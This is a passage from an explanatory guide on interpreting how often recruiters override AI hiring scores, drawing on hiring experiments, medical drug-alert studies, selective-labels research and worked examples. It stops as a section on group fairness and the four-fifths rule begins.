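Dell'Acqua's experiment shows the same pattern. Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI overrode 47% of its recommendations, while those with the 85% accurate AI overrode only 26%. By the estimates given earlier, about half of the first group's overrides were right, compared with about 30% of the second group's, so the second group did more damage on balance despite overriding less often.

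The condition treats all errors as equally bad. An employer that would rather hold five unnecessary interviews than miss one good applicant might accept many false overrides that advance applicants, but very few that reject them.

### Two very different cases of 2%

Low rates are just as ambiguous. In the next two cases, recruiters open 1,000 applications and make 20 overrides, of which 18 are right.

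| | Accurate software | Inaccurate software |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores | 20 | 300 |
| Wrong scores overridden | 18 | 18 |
| Right scores overridden | 2 | 2 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Override precision | 90% | 90% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 6% |
| Errors left | 4 | 284 |

The recruiters with the accurate software are careful and have little to correct, while those with the inaccurate software approve nearly everything. Checking the 20 overrides wouldn't reveal the difference, because 18 are right in both cases. The employer would have to check some of the 980 unchanged scores.

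A low override rate therefore doesn't prove that the model is good or that recruiters are approving its scores without checking them. The ICO's findings suggest that such rubber-stamping is a real concern, but a low rate is evidence of it only if the employer has a separate estimate of how many scores are wrong.

Suppose experienced staff reread a random sample of the opened applications without seeing the scores, and the employer finds that 10% of the scores were wrong. If recruiters overrode only 2% of opened scores, they can't have caught more than a fifth of the errors, even if every override was right. In general, the detection rate can't be higher than the override rate divided by e, the share of opened scores that are wrong.

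It also helps to know how often recruiters would disagree with the AI if they didn't see its scores. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment research, describes a study that found limited agreement between GPT-4's and recruiters' ratings of real résumés. If a recruiter's own ratings differ from the AI's for one applicant in five, but the recruiter overrides only one score in fifty, the scores are probably influencing the recruiter a lot. That influence could be good if the AI is usually right.

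### Usefulness and trust

If a score can only be right or wrong, either the AI or the reviewer must be wrong whenever they disagree. At an override rate of 25%, then, one or the other was wrong on at least a quarter of the opened applications. The override rate also limits how much reviewers can change the error rate. At 2%, they can raise or lower it by at most two percentage points, and in both of the cases above they lowered it by 1.6 points.

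A low override rate therefore shows that the reviews have little effect on the results, but not whether the AI scores had many errors to correct. The employer might still want to keep the reviews, for example to catch a sudden fault in the software.

Software with a high override rate can still be useful. The first supermarket's recruiters overrode a quarter of the scores they opened, but 65% of the applicants the software passed were qualified, compared with 18% of all applicants. Recruiters could save a lot of time by starting with the applicants it passed.

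The rate is also a poor measure of trust. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that following a tool's advice is different from trusting it. The child-welfare hotline's call workers might have believed a risk score and still decided against investigating, because they also had to consider recent investigations and the resources available. A recruiter might likewise accept that an applicant deserves a high score but reject the person for wanting a different location. Conversely, people sometimes have to rely on a system they don't trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on AI-assisted decisions.

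Reviewers may also agree with a score because they would have made the same decision anyway. Before the hotline had its tool, call workers investigated 58% of the cases that the tool would have marked as mandatory. Afterwards, they investigated 71% of such cases. Most of the agreement would probably have existed without the tool, and the tool's influence was closer to the 13-point difference than to the full 71%. An employer can make a similar comparison by scoring applications from before it bought the software and checking how often recruiters' decisions matched the scores.

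### What hospitals have learned from drug alerts

Medicine has much more evidence on overrides than hiring does. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the hospital's software may warn about an allergy, a high dose or a dangerous combination with another drug. The doctor can change the prescription or override the alert. Researchers have counted these overrides for more than 20 years, and some have also checked patients' records to judge whether each one was appropriate.

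*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies. Across them, doctors overrode 46% to 96% of alerts, and 29% to 100% of the overrides were appropriate. One of the studies, by Nanji and colleagues, shows how little can be inferred from the override rate about the share of overrides that are appropriate.

| Type of alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
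|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts almost equally often, but nearly all of the allergy overrides were correct and nearly all of the kidney overrides were wrong.

#### When almost every alert is wrong

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, studied 382 alerts in the emergency department of a hospital in Seoul. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse checked the patients' records and found that 28 of the alerts were appropriate. Doctors had overridden 355 alerts, or 93%, and 340 of those overrides were justified.

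The formula works here too if e is the share of alerts that were inappropriate, which was 93%. The doctors overrode 340 of the 354 inappropriate alerts, a detection rate of 96%, and 15 of the 28 appropriate ones, a false override rate of 54%. Their override precision was 96%, but they would have reached 93% by overriding alerts at random. An employer should therefore compare its override precision with the share of opened scores that are wrong, because a high precision may just mean that the software is often wrong.

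*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how doctors who get too many false alarms start to override alerts out of habit and miss the real warnings. Recruiters whose software produces many wrong scores could develop the same habit.

The 93% applies to a selected sample of alerts, not to the whole hospital. Park and colleagues chose 20 types of alert that doctors often overrode, then took 200 cases that the computer log recorded as overridden and 182 that it recorded as accepted. At least 155 of the "accepted" alerts were actually overrides. In many of these cases, the doctor had cancelled the prescription and entered it again within 48 hours. An earlier study of the same system used only the log and reported a rate of 62%. The choice of alerts and a change of supplier may also explain part of the difference.

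Recruiters can override a score without the log recording it. For example, a recruiter might leave an applicant's low score unchanged and add the person to the shortlist as a referral. An employer that counts only changed scores would miss this override.

Experts don't always agree on which overrides are right. Researchers measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Poly and colleagues found values from 0.79 to 0.97, but in the Seoul study kappa was only 0.28 for whether the doctor's response was appropriate. Judging job applicants is probably no easier than judging doctors' responses.

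Even in medicine, researchers often count overrides without assessing whether they were appropriate. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 reviews of research on medical alerts. Ten covered the override rate, but only three covered whether overrides were appropriate.

### Published rates from hiring

There appear to be no published override rates for AI screening scores in real hiring. Metaview's guide for recruiters says there is "no right number" of overrides and doesn't give a typical one.

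The closest figure comes from the Danish job portal Jobindex, where recruiters skipped the AI's list of recommended candidates for 37% of jobs, according to Kaya and Bogers. But a recruiter who skips the list hasn't disagreed with any particular recommendation. Recruiters often based this choice on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill.

Override rates in experiments by Dell'Acqua and the Joint Research Centre ranged from 26% to 47%, higher than an employer might expect. The researchers designed both the tasks and the advice, so these rates aren't useful targets for a real employer. The 22% exception rate in the study of 445 hiring managers isn't comparable either, because it counts pairs of applicants.

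A published average override rate would be of limited use, because unusually good software and unusually careless recruiters should both lower an employer's rate.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

Studies of how people use AI advice have had the same problem with simple counts. Eight of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review measured how often people agreed with the AI, and eight measured how often people switched to its answer. Neither rate shows whether people were right to agree or switch. Ratings of trust or confidence don't show this either, because people can give high ratings to a system that simply agrees with them.

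Researchers therefore try to measure "appropriate reliance", which means following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. The simplest method uses two error rates. Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that people follow (1 − d), and under-reliance is the share of right advice that they reject (f).

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes several ways to report the two sides of appropriate reliance, including as separate rates, a sum or a ratio. Adding the rates can mislead, as the supermarkets show. The first chain has 40% over-reliance and 10% under-reliance, and its rival has 30% and 20%, so both total 50%. Yet one chain's overrides reduced errors, while the other's more than doubled them.

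A newer method, which ten of the 22 experiments used, looks only at cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. The person makes a decision, sees the AI's advice and then makes a final decision. Two measures come out of this:

- Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right.
- Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

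Suppose a recruiter rates 100 applications before seeing the AI's scores and disagrees with the AI on 30 of them. The AI is right on 20 of those and the recruiter on the other 10. After seeing the scores, the recruiter switches to the AI's rating on 12 of the 20, a relative AI reliance of 60%, and keeps their own rating on 7 of the 10, a relative self-reliance of 70%.

The scores helped the recruiter. On these same 30 applications, the recruiter made 20 mistakes alone and 11 after seeing the scores. The AI alone would have made 10. An employer that compared the recruiter's results only with unaided decisions would not see that the AI did slightly better by itself.

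This method takes more time because recruiters have to rate every application in the test twice. It also needs a reliable correct answer for each application. Nearly all the experiments in the review used novices, and about a third used simulated AI, so they are more useful for their methods than for typical figures for recruiters.

### Breaking down the rate

Most employers won't run such a test often, but they can learn more from the overrides they already record by splitting them up.

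Metaview recommends counting overrides in each direction. If almost all of them advance people with low scores, for example, the AI may be scoring those people too harshly on one criterion. The employer should divide each count by the number of scores opened on that side of the cut-off. The first supermarket's recruiters made 55 overrides that rejected people and only 20 that advanced them, mainly because they opened twice as many passes as fails. The rates were much closer, as they overrode 27.5% of the passes they opened and 20% of the fails.

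Comparing reviewers' override rates can also be useful, but the reviewer with the highest rate isn't necessarily the worst. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* looked at the 62 prescribers who most often overrode drug interaction alerts in a group of US primary care practices, and found that 68% of a sample of their overrides were appropriate. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which covered alerts about drugs that can harm the kidneys, only 29% of the sampled overrides were appropriate. The 25 doctors who overrode most did so 95% of the time, compared with 79% for the others, but the others' overrides were appropriate only slightly more often.

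Override rates may also differ because reviewers handle different cases. In *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*, emergency doctors overrode 57% of alerts for the most severely ill patients and 69% for the least ill. Junior doctors overrode 64% of alerts and senior doctors 56%, and a difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. An employer should compare recruiters who work on the same kind of job, or give them all the same set of applications.

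Recruiters' recorded reasons can show which overrides point to a fault in the software. If 20 of the supermarket's 75 overrides were based on something an applicant said on the phone, only the other 55 suggest that the AI misjudged the application. Reasons are often missing, though. In two Saudi hospitals, staff overrode 95% of alerts and gave no reason in 38% of cases, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*. Even a recorded reason may reveal little about the alert. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, one of the most common reasons was "will monitor", which describes what the doctor plans to do next. A recruiter who writes "will check at interview" is also describing a next step.

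Review time can help explain a low override rate. If a recruiter changes 2% of scores after spending two minutes on each application, the software may be accurate, but if the recruiter spends only five seconds, careful reading is unlikely. A long review time is weaker evidence, because the recruiter may have left the application open while doing something else. It is best to measure only the time up to the decision, because including the time spent filling in a correction form would make overrides look more careful than they were.

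#### Changes over time

A falling override rate can be good or bad news. Suppose the first supermarket's rate drops from 25% to 15% of opened scores. The vendor may have improved the software so that only 10% of scores are wrong. If recruiters still catch 60% of errors and override 10% of correct scores, the rate is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 15%. Or the software may still get 30% of scores wrong, but recruiters have become less attentive and now catch only 36% of errors and override 6% of correct scores. The rate is then also 0.3 × 0.36 + 0.7 × 0.06 = 15%.

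| | Before | Better software | Less attentive recruiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 25% | 15% | 15% |
| Wrong scores before review | 30% | 10% | 30% |
| Wrong scores after review | 19% | 13% | 23% |

With the better software, the same recruiters' overrides now add errors, although the results are still better than before. The chain should therefore ask them to override less, or only when they can point to clear evidence.

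Ray and colleagues propose a better trend to watch in medicine, the share of alerts that doctors respond to appropriately. They would treat a large, lasting fall from an earlier baseline as a sign of alert fatigue, after allowing for other causes such as a heavier workload. They also suggest comparing types of alert, because fatigue is more likely if doctors override all types about equally often than if they single out one. Nobody has tested the proposal yet, but an employer could make the same comparison between criteria. A recruiter who overrides scores on every criterion at the same rate may not be distinguishing good scores from bad ones.

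### Planting test cases

An employer can measure the detection rate directly by planting applications with scores it knows are wrong among the real ones. The glitch at the child-welfare hotline was an accidental test of this kind, but an employer can run one without putting anyone at risk. It could take old applications that several experienced recruiters agreed on, remove the names and give each a wrong score. It shouldn't give wrong scores to current applicants, because some of them might miss out on a job.

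Suppose the supermarket plants 50 wrong scores and its recruiters override 30 of them. The estimated detection rate is 60%, but with so few cases the true rate could easily be higher or lower. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 50) = 0.136

so the plausible range is roughly 46% to 74%. With 200 planted errors, it would narrow to about 53% to 67%. This is enough to tell a careful team from one that approves everything, but 50 cases spread over ten recruiters would say almost nothing about any one of them.

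The test must also include correct scores, because recruiters who override everything would catch all the planted errors. If recruiters override 5 of 50 correct scores in the test, the false override rate is about 10%, with a plausible range of roughly 3% to 22%.

The planted errors should also resemble real ones. Recruiters will spot a nurse's application with a high score for a driving job, but catching that error doesn't show that they would notice a missing year of experience. The employer should include both wrongly high and wrongly low scores and report the results for each separately. It should spread the test over several weeks, because a sudden batch of strange scores would make recruiters more careful than usual. Recruiters should know that the employer runs such tests, but not which applications are part of them.

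With estimates of d and f, the employer can finally get something useful out of the override rate for real applications. Rearranging the formula gives the share of opened scores that are wrong:

e = (override rate − f) ÷ (d − f)

For the first supermarket, this is (0.25 − 0.10) ÷ (0.60 − 0.10) = 30%, which is correct. But the estimate depends on the test's accuracy. If the true detection rate were 46%, the same calculation would give 42%, and if it were 74%, it would give 23%. Uncertainty about f widens the range further. If d and f are nearly equal, the calculation is useless, because recruiters are overriding right and wrong scores at nearly the same rate.

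## Checking overrides and deciding when to change the criteria or the model

Test cases with known errors show how often recruiters catch wrong scores, but not whether a recruiter was right about a particular applicant. An employer needs some idea of whether recruiters' overrides were right before it changes a role profile because of them, since the change will affect every later applicant.

How an applicant does later is weak evidence of whether a single override was right, because a good applicant can have a bad interview and a recruiter with a poor reason can get lucky. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) distinguishes a good outcome from a good decision. Luck matters less across a large group of overrides, but many of the outcomes are missing.

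### The missing outcomes

Suppose an insurance company's recruiters made 100 overrides last year while hiring claims handlers. They advanced 40 applicants with low scores and rejected 60 with high ones. An override counts as right here if it advanced someone who could pass the interview or rejected someone who couldn't.

| | Advanced despite a low score | Rejected despite a high score | All |
|---|---|---|---|
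| Overrides | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Right | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| Wrong | 16 | 36 | 52 |
| Share right, as the company sees it | 60% | Unknown | 60% |

The company interviewed only the first 40, so it would conclude that 60% of the overrides were right. The true figure is 48%, so the overrides did slightly more harm than good. The company's figure is too high because it has results only for the applicants with low scores, and the recruiters were better at finding good applicants among those than at finding weak ones among the high scores.

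This is the selective labels problem again. Lakkaraju and colleagues described it formally in 2017, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), and medical researchers have long known a version of it as verification bias. If doctors order a definitive test only for patients who seem ill, nobody learns how many of the others had the disease. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where courts can't find out whether a defendant they kept in jail would have come back for trial.

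Selective labels can also make the AI look worse than it is. The recruiters picked 40 strong-looking applicants from several hundred low scorers, so the fact that 60% of them passed the interview doesn't show that most low scores are wrong. Statistical methods can partly correct for this selection, though *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) notes a complication when the decision-maker saw information that the data don't include. For example, a recruiter may have learned something in a phone call with an applicant, so it helps to record what the applicant said.

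Metaview, a vendor, advises recruiters to check, when a job closes, how the candidates they advanced despite a low rating did at the screening call. If most failed, the reasons for the overrides were probably weak. If most passed, the profile gives too little weight to something about these candidates. The advice is sensible, but it covers only the first column of the table.

### A blind second reader

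The company can ask someone else to judge the same evidence for the 60 rejected applicants. Medical researchers do this when an outcome can never be known. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' estimates of what would have happened to patients whose recovery couldn't be observed because of treatment decisions. The estimates are imperfect, but the alternative is to leave those patients out.

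The second reader should see neither the score nor the override, because seeing an earlier decision can influence their own. In breast cancer screening in England, two readers examine each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests, and at some centres the second reader can see the first one's decision. In *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (2021), Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues analysed the results for 1.1 million women. When the first reader had recalled a woman at her first screening, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see that decision and 69.8% if they couldn't. Seeing a decision not to recall made no difference.

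The effect is modest, and the study was not an experiment, so differences between centres may explain part of it. But the mammogram readers were trained specialists who each read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. A recruiter who sees that a colleague has already rejected a candidate may well be easier to sway than they were.

For the insurance company, a blind review could work like this:

1. Mix the 60 disputed applications with 60 undisputed ones, so that the reader can't guess which are which.
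2. Provide the original résumé, the role profile and any fact the first recruiter learned elsewhere, but not the recruiter's conclusion.
3. Ask the reader to advance or reject each applicant.
4. Send disagreements between the recruiter and the reader to a third person, who also sees no earlier verdict.

Reading the 120 applications at four minutes each takes eight hours, plus the third person's time. The extra reading has diminishing returns. In a study of 99,013 mammograms, *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, the first reader recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 had cancer. A second reader, who didn't see the first reader's decisions, recalled another 612, of whom 82 had cancer. That is about 13% of the additional women, compared with 21% of those the first reader recalled. A third reader can limit unnecessary recalls by settling disagreements. *Service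 and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* cites evidence that this lowers recall rates and misses few extra cancers.

Blind agreement is still only an opinion, because the two readers may share a prejudice.

### Interviewing some rejected applicants at random

The company can estimate how many of these rejections were wrong by interviewing a random sample of the people its recruiters wanted to reject. Suppose it interviews 15 of the 60 and 9 pass. The best estimate is that 60% of the rejections were wrong, but with so few interviews the true share could plausibly be from about 36% to 80%.

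Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, describes an experiment of this kind at a company hiring software engineers. An algorithm scored about 40,000 applicants and approved the roughly 800 it estimated had at least a 10% chance of a job offer. Half of those 800, chosen at random, automatically got an interview, and the rest went through the usual human screening.

Cowgill points out that only applicants on whom the algorithm and the screeners disagree can show which method is better. Because of the coin flip, the company interviewed applicants whom the algorithm picked but the screeners would have rejected. These applicants were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer than those whom both picked, and 18% more likely to accept one.

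The screeners in this experiment didn't see the algorithm's scores, so their rejections were not overrides in the usual sense. A recruiter who has seen a high score and still rejects the applicant may have a better reason. But the result shows that experienced people can reject many good applicants without anyone noticing.

The main drawback is the interview time, and Cowgill's company set the 10% threshold partly according to how many extra interviews it could handle. If each interview takes two people an hour, the insurance company's 15 interviews would take 30 hours of work. The company can leave applicants who lack something compulsory, such as a licence, out of the lottery. There is no need to also reject at random some of the people recruiters wanted to advance. That would harm them, and their outcomes are available anyway.

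### Comparing later results

Companies should compare the interview pass rate of low scorers whom recruiters advanced with that of the applicants who would otherwise have been interviewed, usually those just above the cut-off. Comparing them with all high scorers would set too high a standard. Companies can also use later results to compare whole screening methods. In the two experiments in *Better Together* (2025), finalists chosen with the help of AI interview reports passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than those chosen from résumés.

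Comparing recruiters can also fill in some of the missing outcomes without extra interviews. Suppose the company randomly assigns 100 high-scoring applicants to each of two recruiters. The lenient one rejects 10, and 54 of the other 90 pass the interview. The strict one rejects 40, and 42 of the other 60 pass. The strict recruiter's 30 extra rejections therefore included about 12 people who would have passed, so about 40% of those rejections were wrong, even though the strict recruiter had the higher interview pass rate (70%, compared with 60%).

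This calculation assumes that the strict recruiter would also reject everyone the lenient one rejects, and it needs far more than 200 applicants to be reliable. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, applied the same idea to data from a Fortune 500 firm that assigned applications to screeners at random. The applicants strict screeners advanced were no more likely to be hired than those lenient screeners advanced, so the strict screeners don't seem to have been better at spotting weak applicants.

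#### Interviewers who know about the override

A later interview is a weak test of an override if the interviewer knows a colleague made it. The interviewer may trust the colleague and look for strengths, or trust the AI score and look for the weakness it supposedly reflects. If the recruiter who made the override also conducts the interview, the result mostly shows whether they have changed their mind.

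The company Cowgill studied avoided this problem by hiding the experiment from interviewers and applicants. When the coin flip gave someone an interview, the database entry looked as if a human screener had chosen them. An employer that doesn't want to create misleading entries can instead hide the scores and the history of changes until the interviewers have submitted their ratings.

Even a blind interview measures only what interviewers like. Job performance is a better standard, but few applicants are hired and rated. In the data Li and colleagues used, only 296 of nearly 49,000 earlier applicants had a performance rating.

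### From repeated overrides to a change

When recruiters keep overriding scores for the same reason, the employer should look for a common cause. Metaview advises recruiters to read the override reasons for a job at the end of each week, group those that mean the same thing and take each group to the hiring manager. If the manager approves a change to the profile, the recruiter makes it and reads a few of the next ratings before trusting them again.

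This advice is practical, but the vendor assumes the profile is at fault. The problem may be elsewhere, so the employer should find the cause behind each group of override reasons before changing anything.

| Cause | Typical sign | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Misread data | The résumé contains something that the extracted version lacks | Restore the data and report the fault to the vendor |
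| A criterion | The software has the right text but gives credit for only one kind of experience | Reword the criterion |
| A weight | The result for each criterion is right, but the total seems wrong | Change the weight |
| The cut-off | Everything is right, and the applicants are just below the line | Move the cut-off |
| The model | Similar applicants get different results, and no edit explains why | Change the model's instructions or retrain it |

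It makes sense to check the data first, because missing text can look like any of the other faults. The employer should then make the smallest change that addresses the whole group of overrides, since a larger one also alters correct scores.

The number of overrides needed to justify action depends on the cause. Two misread résumés with the same layout are enough to report a fault, because anyone can verify it. Changing a criterion's weight is a matter of judgement and needs more support. If all the overrides came from one recruiter, a blind second reader should review them before the weight is changed. The employer should also check whether recruiters reviewed low scores for other applicants with the same background and did not override them.

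#### A system that improved through corrections

*Building Interpretable Feature Representations for Resume-Vacancy Matching by Distilling Production LLM Signals* (Chekin, Malyugin and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in a working product. The system rates each applicant on eight features, such as job title, seniority and how recently the applicant used a skill. Recruiters can confirm or change the ratings.

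For three weeks after a pilot launch, the developers read the recruiters' corrections, grouped the recurring errors and wrote a general rule for each group. They tested the rules on 55 newly found errors and on a fixed set of 192 ratings that people had already reviewed. Each rule had to correct the error, work on related cases, produce a suitable explanation and cause no new mistakes in the fixed set. Three changes to the language model's instructions met these conditions.

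Sometimes the developers had to do more than reword a rule. The system originally gave one rating for matching skills, but recruiters objected to that rating when an applicant hadn't used a skill for years. The developers replaced it with four ratings, including one for how recently the applicant had used the skills.

An employer can keep its own fixed set of applications, perhaps 100 that several people have agreed on, and rescore them after every edit. It should replace some of them from time to time. Chekin and colleagues note that their cases were not an independent test because they had used them to develop the changes.

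### Fifteen overrides and one edit

Suppose the insurance company has 600 applicants for its next group of claims handlers, and the cut-off is 60. One criterion gives 30 points for "two years of claims handling at an insurer". In a month, recruiters raise 22 scores. For 15 of them, the reason given is that the applicant handled claims for another kind of employer, such as a car-hire firm or a housing association.

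The 15 applicants scored between 35 and 55. The software read their résumés correctly and applied the criterion as written, so neither the data nor the model needs correcting. Lowering the cut-off to 35 would pass all 15, but also many people who have never handled a claim. Reducing the criterion's weight would lower the scores of applicants who have experience at an insurer. The smallest change that would address all 15 overrides is to reword the criterion as "two years of handling insurance or damage claims for any employer".

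The company rescores everyone, and 43 applicants move across the cut-off.

| Applicants | Score before the edit | Score after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 15 whose scores recruiters had overridden | Wrongly low, corrected by hand | Right |
| 18 others with similar experience | Wrongly low | Right |
| 7 shop workers who dealt with refunds for damaged goods | Right | Wrongly high |
| 3 "motor team advisers" at insurers | Right | Wrongly low |

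The edit replaces all 15 overrides and helps 18 people whose applications nobody had opened. However, the software now wrongly scores 10 people it had scored correctly under the old wording. It had apparently given the three advisers credit because they worked for an insurer, and the new wording no longer mentions insurers.

The AI's errors among these 43 people fall from 33 to 10. But recruiters had already corrected 15 of the 33, so the real improvement is from 18 errors to 10. A second edit could exclude shop refunds and include claims teams at insurers under any job title. Until then, recruiters can override the 10 new errors.

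The company would have missed those errors if it had checked only the original 15 applicants, because it wrote the new criterion to fit them. It needs to read the applications of the other 28 people whose scores crossed the cut-off in either direction. It should also read a random sample of applications whose scores didn't cross it, since the new wording may still miss some qualified people.

Some scores may change for reasons unrelated to the edit. When Chekin and colleagues had a language model rate 5,000 pairs of jobs and résumés five times each, all five ratings agreed in 86.7% to 98.7% of cases, depending on the feature. An employer can first rescore a sample with the old wording to see how much the scores vary without an edit.

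### West Monroe's test with Gem

An employer can also look for repeated errors by running the AI alongside its usual process, as West Monroe did in its six-month test with Gem. West Monroe was cautious about AI from the start. Its chief people officer, Tanya Moore, said in January 2025 that the company didn't trust AI enough to let it cut 500 candidates to 10 (McGlauflin, 2025, *Why one consulting firm is taking a more analog approach*). Recruiters relied more on searches and on questions about required experience, which took longer.

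A parallel test can find good candidates whom overrides would miss, and IT Brew reports that West Monroe runs similar tests twice a year.

However, West Monroe had Gem's tool adjusted to match its own reviewers' standards, and the article doesn't report whether the candidates those reviewers preferred did better later. If the reviewers were wrong about some of them, the adjustment made the tool worse. Blind interviews with candidates from both lists would have helped settle whether they were.

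Smaller employers can use a simpler check. In *Your AI System Just Rejected the Candidate You Actually Needed*, Hoegener (2026) recommends that a recruiter review a sample of AI-rejected candidates every quarter. Hoegener treats any qualified person in the sample as a sign that the filters are too rigid, but every filter rejects some qualified people. It matters more what share of the sample is qualified and whether those candidates have something in common.

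### When to retrain the model

Retraining is the right remedy when the errors form a clear pattern, nothing in the profile explains them, and the employer has enough reliable examples of correct answers. This applies mainly to models that learned from past employees. If the job has changed a lot since those people were hired, the model needs new examples. Where a language model applies written criteria, the employer should try clearer instructions before retraining.

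Retraining can't settle a disagreement about what a criterion means. In the system developed by Chekin and colleagues, recruiters' recorded ratings matched the model's in every case for five of the eight features, but in only 72% of cases for seniority. The researchers suggest that some recruiters call a candidate "senior" when others would say "mid-level". Training the model on more data from both groups would teach it an average of their definitions.

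When a vendor owns the model, the employer can usually ask for retraining but not order it. The vendor may refuse, especially if other customers use the same model and are happy with it. Moore told IT Brew that West Monroe likes to work with smaller vendors because they still want to work closely with their clients. An employer with less influence can negotiate some terms before it signs:

- a deadline for investigating errors that the employer reports
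- notice before the vendor changes the model
- a chance to run the new version on the employer's fixed set of applications
- the option to keep the old version for a while if the new one does worse

If the vendor won't retrain a model that keeps making the same serious error, the employer can stop using the score for that job.

### The danger of training on overrides

Overrides are an incomplete set of corrections for retraining the model, because recruiters override only scores they have opened and don't record everything they notice. Chekin and colleagues report that the recruiter reviews about 50 of the roughly 150 candidates for a typical job. Recruiters filled in the correction form for 120 of 873 reviewed candidates. If the developers had treated the scores of the other 753 as confirmed, they might have trained the model on its own mistakes.

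A model that learns only from people it accepted can make increasingly confident predictions. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a simple example in which a model accepts only one type of case, and all of those cases succeed. Each time it retrains on them, the best fit is the most extreme setting available, because the data no longer include any cases of the other type.

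Overrides also carry the recruiters' biases. Cowgill's theory predicts that if screeners are biased and perfectly consistent, a model trained on the results will copy the bias exactly. It will also look very accurate, because developers test it against the screeners' past decisions. If the screeners are biased but inconsistent, they sometimes let through people they would normally reject. The model can then learn from how those people did and become less biased than the screeners.

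What the model is trained to predict therefore matters. Li and colleagues warn against two common methods: training a model to predict whom recruiters will interview, and counting everyone who was not interviewed as a failure. Both assume the recruiter is always right. The researchers instead trained their models on the hiring results of applicants who were interviewed.

Researchers have suggested safer ways to use people's judgements:

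- **Learn only where experts agree.** De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, train a model on experts' decisions where different experts seem to decide alike, and on outcomes elsewhere. With data from a child-welfare hotline, this made the model more precise about high-risk cases that the usual outcome, a child's removal from home, didn't capture. They warn that experts may agree because they share a bias.
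- **Turn corrections into rules.** Chekin and colleagues use recruiters' corrections to improve the instructions for a language model. That model then labels a large set of jobs and résumés again, and a smaller, faster model learns from the new labels. The rules apply to every applicant in the set, including those whom no recruiter opened, but a bad rule also spreads to all of them.

Employers should ask whether and how their vendor trains its model on overrides. If it does, they should at least exclude from the training data any overrides that have no stated reason or that a blind second reader disagreed with.

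### Learning from applicants the system wouldn't pick

These methods help little with kinds of applicants the employer has rarely interviewed. Li and colleagues tested a model designed to find such applicants. They used 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at the Fortune 500 firm, which rejected 95% of applicants at the résumé stage.

A standard model ranks applicants by their predicted chance of being hired. The exploring model adds a bonus for uncertainty:

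score = predicted chance + 1.96 × uncertainty

The uncertainty is higher for applicants who differ more from those in the training data. Suppose one applicant has a predicted chance of 20% with an uncertainty of 2 points, and another has 15% with an uncertainty of 8 points. The standard model ranks the first applicant higher. The exploring model adds a bonus for uncertainty, which raises their scores to about 24 and 31, so it selects the second. Once the model is updated with results for several similar people, the uncertainty falls and the bonus shrinks. If those people do badly, the model stops selecting applicants like them.

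| | Recruiters | Standard model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected applicants whom the firm would hire | 10% | 32% | 27% |
| Selected applicants who are Black or Hispanic | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |

Both models did much better than the recruiters. The exploring model had a slightly lower hiring rate than the standard one, perhaps because it tried unfamiliar applicants.

The researchers tested the models on past data, not in live hiring, so the selective labels problem affected their tests too. They had to estimate the two models' hiring rates from similar applicants who got interviews, and each model could learn only from people the recruiters had also chosen. "Hired" also meant that the firm's own managers liked the person. Among the few workers with performance ratings, higher model scores were at least not associated with worse performance.

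Exploration can benefit applicants and other employers more than the firm that pays for it. In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2014) hired 952 randomly chosen workers in an online marketplace and posted public evaluations of their work. These workers had more success finding jobs afterwards, and Pallais concludes that some had been out of work only because no employer had an incentive to try them.

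An employer can explore on a small scale without a special model. The insurance company could reserve 5 of every 100 interviews for applicants with backgrounds it has rarely seen, choose those applicants by lottery, and not tell the interviewers why they were selected. After a few hiring rounds, it would have some evidence about people neither its software nor its recruiters would have picked.

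## How overrides change the treatment of different groups

Overrides can change how an employer treats different groups of applicants, such as women and men. Recruiters may correct scores that were unfair to one group, or introduce bias when the scores were reasonably fair. An employer that audits only the scores can't tell which has happened, because the audit leaves out what the recruiters did afterwards.

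### Scores that pass and decisions that fail

US employers often compare groups using the four-fifths rule, which comes from guidance by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law. The employer divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign if the difference is also statistically significant. Bommasani and colleagues note that such a result can lead to an investigation but doesn't necessarily mean the employer broke the law.

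Suppose a logistics company uses AI to score 500 women and 500 men for shift manager jobs.

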